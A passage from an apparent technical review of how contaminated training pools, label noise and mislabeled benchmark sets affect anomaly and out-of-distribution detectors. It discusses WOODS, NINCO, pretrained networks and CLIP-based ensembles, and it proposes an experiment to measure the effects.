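In the earlier example with a single sensor, healthy readings follow N(0, 1), and 2% of the pool comes from worn bearings, with readings around 6. Now suppose the pump can also develop a leaking seal, which never happened while the engineer was collecting the pool. A leaking seal gives readings around 3.5, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how many readings from each fault the detectors catch.

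| Detector | Worn bearing (in the pool) | Leaking seal (not in the pool) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100% | 84% |
| Flexible density model, 2% contamination | 11% | 84% |
| Single bell curve, 2% contamination | 100% | 15% |

A researcher who tested only on worn bearings would conclude that contamination ruins the flexible model but doesn't harm the single bell curve. One who tested only on leaking seals would conclude the opposite.

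To measure both effects, a researcher would train the same detector on a clean pool and on a contaminated one, then test both versions on the contaminating fault and on a different fault. The clean version provides a baseline, because some faults, like the leaking seal here, are harder to detect even without contamination.

*Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this design. Its pool contains normal records and some anomalies, a separate set holds confirmed anomalies of the same kind, and the test set adds new kinds. On a small artificial dataset, an autoencoder that treated the whole pool as normal missed the kind of anomaly in the pool but still detected new kinds to some extent. A classifier trained on the pool and the confirmed anomalies detected the known kind but missed new kinds, which could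 fall on the normal side of the boundary it drew between normal records and known anomalies.

Their own method combines the two approaches. If α is the contamination rate, then

(1 − α) × average loss on normal records = average loss on the pool − α × average loss on anomalies

so the confirmed anomalies let the engineer calculate what the loss would be on a clean pool. Take the penalty x²/2 from the earlier example. It averages 0.5 on healthy readings and about 18.1 on worn-bearing ones, which makes 0.852 across the pool. Subtracting 0.02 × 18.1 leaves 0.49, which is exactly the healthy readings' share.

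The engineer has to know α, and the confirmed faults must be the same kinds as those in the pool. If the pool contains leaking seals and the engineer has confirmed only worn bearings, the formula subtracts the wrong loss, and the detector still learns to accept leaking seals.

Takahashi and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best earlier one on eight datasets. But a test like theirs shows how well a method handles new kinds of input only if each kind is scored separately. An AUROC of 80% on an even mixture of an old kind and a new one could mean 80% on both, or 95% on the old kind and 65% on the new.

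### What mismatched wild data shows

More evidence on mismatched kinds comes from methods that learn from wild data. WOODS missed far more unfamiliar images when its wild data contained random web images instead of the kind used in the test. The drop in performance was uneven across image collections. The table gives the FPR95 that Katz-Samuels and colleagues report for each collection, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and 10% unfamiliar images in the wild data.

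| Unfamiliar test images | Energy score, no wild data | WOODS, random web images in wild data | WOODS, same kind in wild data |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Scenes, resized | 79.5% | 59.3% | 0.4% |
| Scenes, cropped | 35.3% | 15.0% | 0.9% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 64.2% | 37.9% |

On average, training WOODS with random web images gave about 29% of the improvement over the energy score that it got from training with the kind of outlier it was tested on. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the figure was about 80%. Training on one kind of outlier therefore helps detect others, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task.

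Adding more outliers of one kind helped only a little in detecting another kind. When random images rose from 5% to 50% of the wild data, FPR95 fell from 62.5% to 45.0% on further random images, but only from 74.5% to 69.4% on house numbers.

New kinds of input are sometimes easier to detect than kinds already in the training data. With 10% random images in its wild data, WOODS missed 55.5% of further random images but 15.0% of cropped scenes, a kind absent from that data. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same test images throughout, as each row of the table does.

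Two differences in procedure probably exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in the matched tests but only 50 in the mismatched ones. They also chose settings using the kind of outlier found in the wild data, so in the matched tests they chose settings using the same kind of outlier they tested on.

The detector's design matters too. In the matched tests, Katz-Samuels and colleagues got the best results from their variant with a separate small network. They expected it to do worse than the energy version in mismatched tests, and in some experiments it did. The energy score can already detect some unfamiliar images without any wild data, while the separate network learns to detect them only from the wild data.

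These results may not apply directly to a contaminated normal pool. WOODS learns to reject the outliers in its wild data, so it benefits less when the outliers at test time are of a different kind. A detector trained on a contaminated pool learns to accept the outliers in it. If that effect were also limited to similar inputs, the harm would mostly affect detection of the kind in the pool, as it did for the flexible density model. But with the single bell curve, the harm spread to other kinds, and we can't tell from the experiments on wild data which of the two models a neural network would resemble.

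### Clean tests of detectors with dirty training data

In most of these studies, only the training set is corrupted. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used clean labels for validation and testing even when 40% of the training labels were wrong, and Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds on clean, labelled records. Clean test data is right for measuring harm, because errors in the test data would hide it. A clean validation set is more of a problem, because it improves decisions that a factory would have to make with corrupted data.

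Mislabeled validation data can lead an engineer to stop training at the wrong point. Suppose technicians tend to mislabel heavy-load hours on hot days as "clogged filter". If the validation records come from the same log, a classifier that has learned to copy this mistake scores higher than one that hasn't, so the engineer keeps the worse classifier. Published results that use clean validation labels don't measure this harm.

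Wrong labels seem to matter less when setting up the detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that only the GRAM detector did better, and only slightly, when they set it up with a small clean set instead of the noisy training labels. But some detectors have settings that must be tuned on unfamiliar examples, and for these they used six ImageNet classes that they knew to be unfamiliar. The pump's engineer can't tune the settings this way for a fault that nobody has seen, because there are no examples of it to use.

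### Unfamiliar test images that are familiar

Test sets of unfamiliar images can also contain familiar ones. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use as unfamiliar data when the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are the familiar data. They counted an image as familiar if it showed an object from any of those classes, even in the background.

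| Collection | Share of images that were familiar |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap was in the categories. Places has a class called "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet has one called "hay". Other overlap could not be seen from the label, as when a photograph of "striped" texture showed a zebra.

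These errors put a floor under the measured error rate. Suppose a share q of the test images are familiar and score like other familiar images. A detector that really accepts a share F of unfamiliar images will then have a measured FPR95 of

(1 − q)F + 0.95q

On Places, a perfect detector would score 56.5%. A detector that misses 10% of unfamiliar images would score 60.6% and one that misses 40% would score 72.7%, so a 30-point difference in miss rate would become a 12-point difference in score.

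The errors can also favour the weaker model. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, which is unfamiliar, with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. The benchmark recorded a miss for a strong network that recognised the oranges with high confidence, and a success for a weaker one that guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. When the researchers removed the familiar images from their sample of Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. Published comparisons on these collections may therefore have understated both the detectors' accuracy and the differences between them.

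Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and the researchers looked at every one. Average results on it hide large failures on particular classes. Their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which look much like ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it often mistook for bagels. The researchers also tested simple artificial images. With one modern network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, although a camera with a covered lens could produce one.

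Later work has partly moved to cleaner tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, a hand-curated collection of 31,807 images in 637 classes. *NegRefine* (2025), a method based on CLIP, uses NINCO and 2,715 images left over from cleaning the older collections. But the older collections are still in use. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard OpenOOD benchmark, which pairs NINCO with SSB-hard.

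Even NINCO's test images may not be new to the detector. Its creators checked that the images show none of ImageNet's classes, but ImageNet's training set may still contain similar images under wrong labels, like those that Rozumnyi and colleagues found in its validation set. To test a detector on new kinds of input, somebody has to inspect the training set as well as the test set.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a pretrained model

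Inspecting the pool becomes impractical when a model was trained on data from the web. Many engineers now adapt a network that another organisation has *pretrained* on a very large dataset, training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own classes, a step called fine-tuning. The pretraining data may therefore already include kinds of input that are new to the engineer's task.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested unfamiliar images that resembled a network's pretraining data. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, kept their features fixed and trained only a final layer (a linear probe) to classify CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images were new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. With one kind of network, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 89.5% after pretraining with ImageNet's labels,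 but only 55.5% after pretraining on the same images without labels, using iBOT. Yet the iBOT network was better at classification and at detecting low-resolution scenes that didn't resemble its pretraining data.

Miyai and colleagues propose that training with labels packs each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay clear of the regions that the final layer assigns to CIFAR-100 classes. Without labels, the images spread out and some land inside those regions. They found the same weakness in CLIP. Detection was more reliable when they measured distances in the pretrained features instead of using the final layer's boundaries.

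This result suggests that seeing a kind of input in training doesn't by itself stop a detector from flagging it later. Both networks had trained on images of the kinds they later had to flag, and the one that had learned to tell those kinds apart did well. A contaminated normal pool is more harmful because it presents the unfamiliar examples as normal. For a web-scale model, it therefore matters both whether a kind of input was in the training data and how the training treated it.

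Bitterwolf and colleagues provide a rough check on whether pretraining helps detect kinds of input never seen before. They compared networks with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes some of NINCO's classes but not others. Pretraining improved detection overall, and it didn't help noticeably more with the classes included in ImageNet-21K than with the rest. The benefit therefore seems to come from better features in general.

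A network may not use what it learned in pretraining. A classifier for ImageNet-21K recognised 92% of the images of Galápagos fur seals, but a detector built on a network pretrained on the same collection flagged almost none of them as unfamiliar. That network had been fine-tuned to sort images into 1,000 classes that didn't include fur seals.

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a different definition of "unfamiliar" for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They argue that a list of unseen categories makes little sense for these models, because the models' concepts have no clear boundaries and outsiders can't inspect most of the training data. They instead count an object as unfamiliar if training is unlikely to have covered it well, either because it has little to do with the main subject of the image or because it appears in an unusual form. To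 find such objects, they use several models that score how well an image matches a description. An object is a hard case if several models flag it and a simple case if the models disagree. People then check the results.

Ten leading models did markedly worse on the 40,000 resulting yes-or-no questions than on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues also report that their examples overlap very little with the training data of open models. However, they selected objects that some models match poorly, so related models are likely to do poorly on them too. The benchmark also tests whether a model answers correctly, while an operator who relies on a detector needs to know whether the system would flag the image. A model can answer wrongly without giving any warning.

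### Whether pretraining protects against corrupted fine-tuning data

Pretraining might help because the network learns features before it is trained on the engineer's corrupted data. In the clearest test so far, run on birds and aircraft by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues in 2024, wrong labels still pushed AUROC towards 50%, even though the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The test used artificial, evenly spread mistakes. It had no matching networks without pretraining, so it doesn't show how much damage pretraining prevented. Fine-tuning also changed the pretrained features, so the wrong labels could affect them.

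A linear probe keeps the features fixed, so wrong labels can't change them. *COOkeD* reports that a linear probe on CLIP suffers less from label noise than a standard classifier. One of its tests uses a set of CIFAR-100 labels, about 40% of which are wrong. The paper also considers zero-shot CLIP, which compares an image with the names of the classes and never uses the engineer's labels, so mistakes in those labels can't affect it. But zero-shot CLIP is much weaker on images unlike those common on the web, such as satellite photographs and close-ups of textures. It was far worse at detecting unfamiliar texture classes than a small network trained on textures.

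The *COOkeD* method averages the class probabilities from a standard classifier, a linear probe and zero-shot CLIP. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 to the correct class of a familiar image, the average is 0.77. If, for an unfamiliar image, each model assigns 0.8 to a different class and splits the rest evenly among many classes, no class averages much more than 0.27. Disagreement therefore lowers the highest average probability and makes the image look unfamiliar. The paper reports that the combination was more robust than existing detectors under label noise and in unusual domains. It can still fail when all three models agree on a wrong class.

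*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that zero-shot CLIP, which avoids the engineer's labels altogether, was less accurate than noise-robust methods that adapted CLIP with unreliable labels. That comparison covers only accuracy, and Mao and colleagues found that accurate noise-robust learners can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

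CLIP can also provide evidence from outside a contaminated pool, as Patra and Ben Taieb used it. Its score on CIFAR-10 is near-perfect, but that dataset shows subjects that are common on the web, such as cats and lorries. Its low score on RealIAD's industrial images is probably a better guide to how well it would perform on photographs of a new pump fault.

Pretraining on more data hasn't removed the underlying problem in language either. In their critique of detectors, Li and colleagues tested BART, their pretrained language model, on inputs from QNLI, a dataset for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. BART had learned a different task, so flagging these inputs would be reasonable, but the uncertainty scores had an FPR95 above 92%. The researchers added no wrong labels, so the result doesn't show how corruption would affect detection. Experiments that corrupt a language model's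 fine-tuning data and then test its detector on new kinds of text would fill this gap.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

NINCO's 64 classes could supply both the contaminants and the test cases. A researcher could build a clean pool of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 64 copies of it, each contaminated with half the images of a different NINCO class. A class has about 92 images, so contamination would be about 1%. The researcher would then train a detector on each pool and test all 65 detectors on the unused half of every class.

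This would give 64 results in which the contaminants and the test images are of the same kind, and 4,032 in which they differ. The researcher would compare each result with the clean detector's result on the same test images, to account for some classes being harder than others. If only the 64 same-kind results got worse, an engineer would mainly have to worry about faults that might already be in the pool. If the other results got worse too, even a small amount of contamination would be a reason to distrust the detector on faults nobody has seen. The harm might also spread only to similar classes, and with so many pairs the researcher could measure how quickly it fades as the classes become less similar.

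The researcher would first have to check the 5,000 photographs by hand, since hidden contaminants would spoil the comparison. A second round could corrupt the validation and reference sets in the same way as the pool. Isolating the effect of pretraining would also require three versions of the network: one with no pretraining, one pretrained on an inspected collection that includes the NINCO classes, and one pretrained on the same collection without them. Training so many networks would take a lot of compute, but the first results would take little, because a nearest-neighbour detector on fixed features needs no retraining when the pool changes.

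The theorems on learnability imply that no such experiment can cover every possible fault. But it would replace a guess about new kinds of input with a measurement, and the pump's engineer could run a small version. With confirmed records of five different faults, six pools would be enough to give 20 results on faults that the contaminated pool didn't contain.
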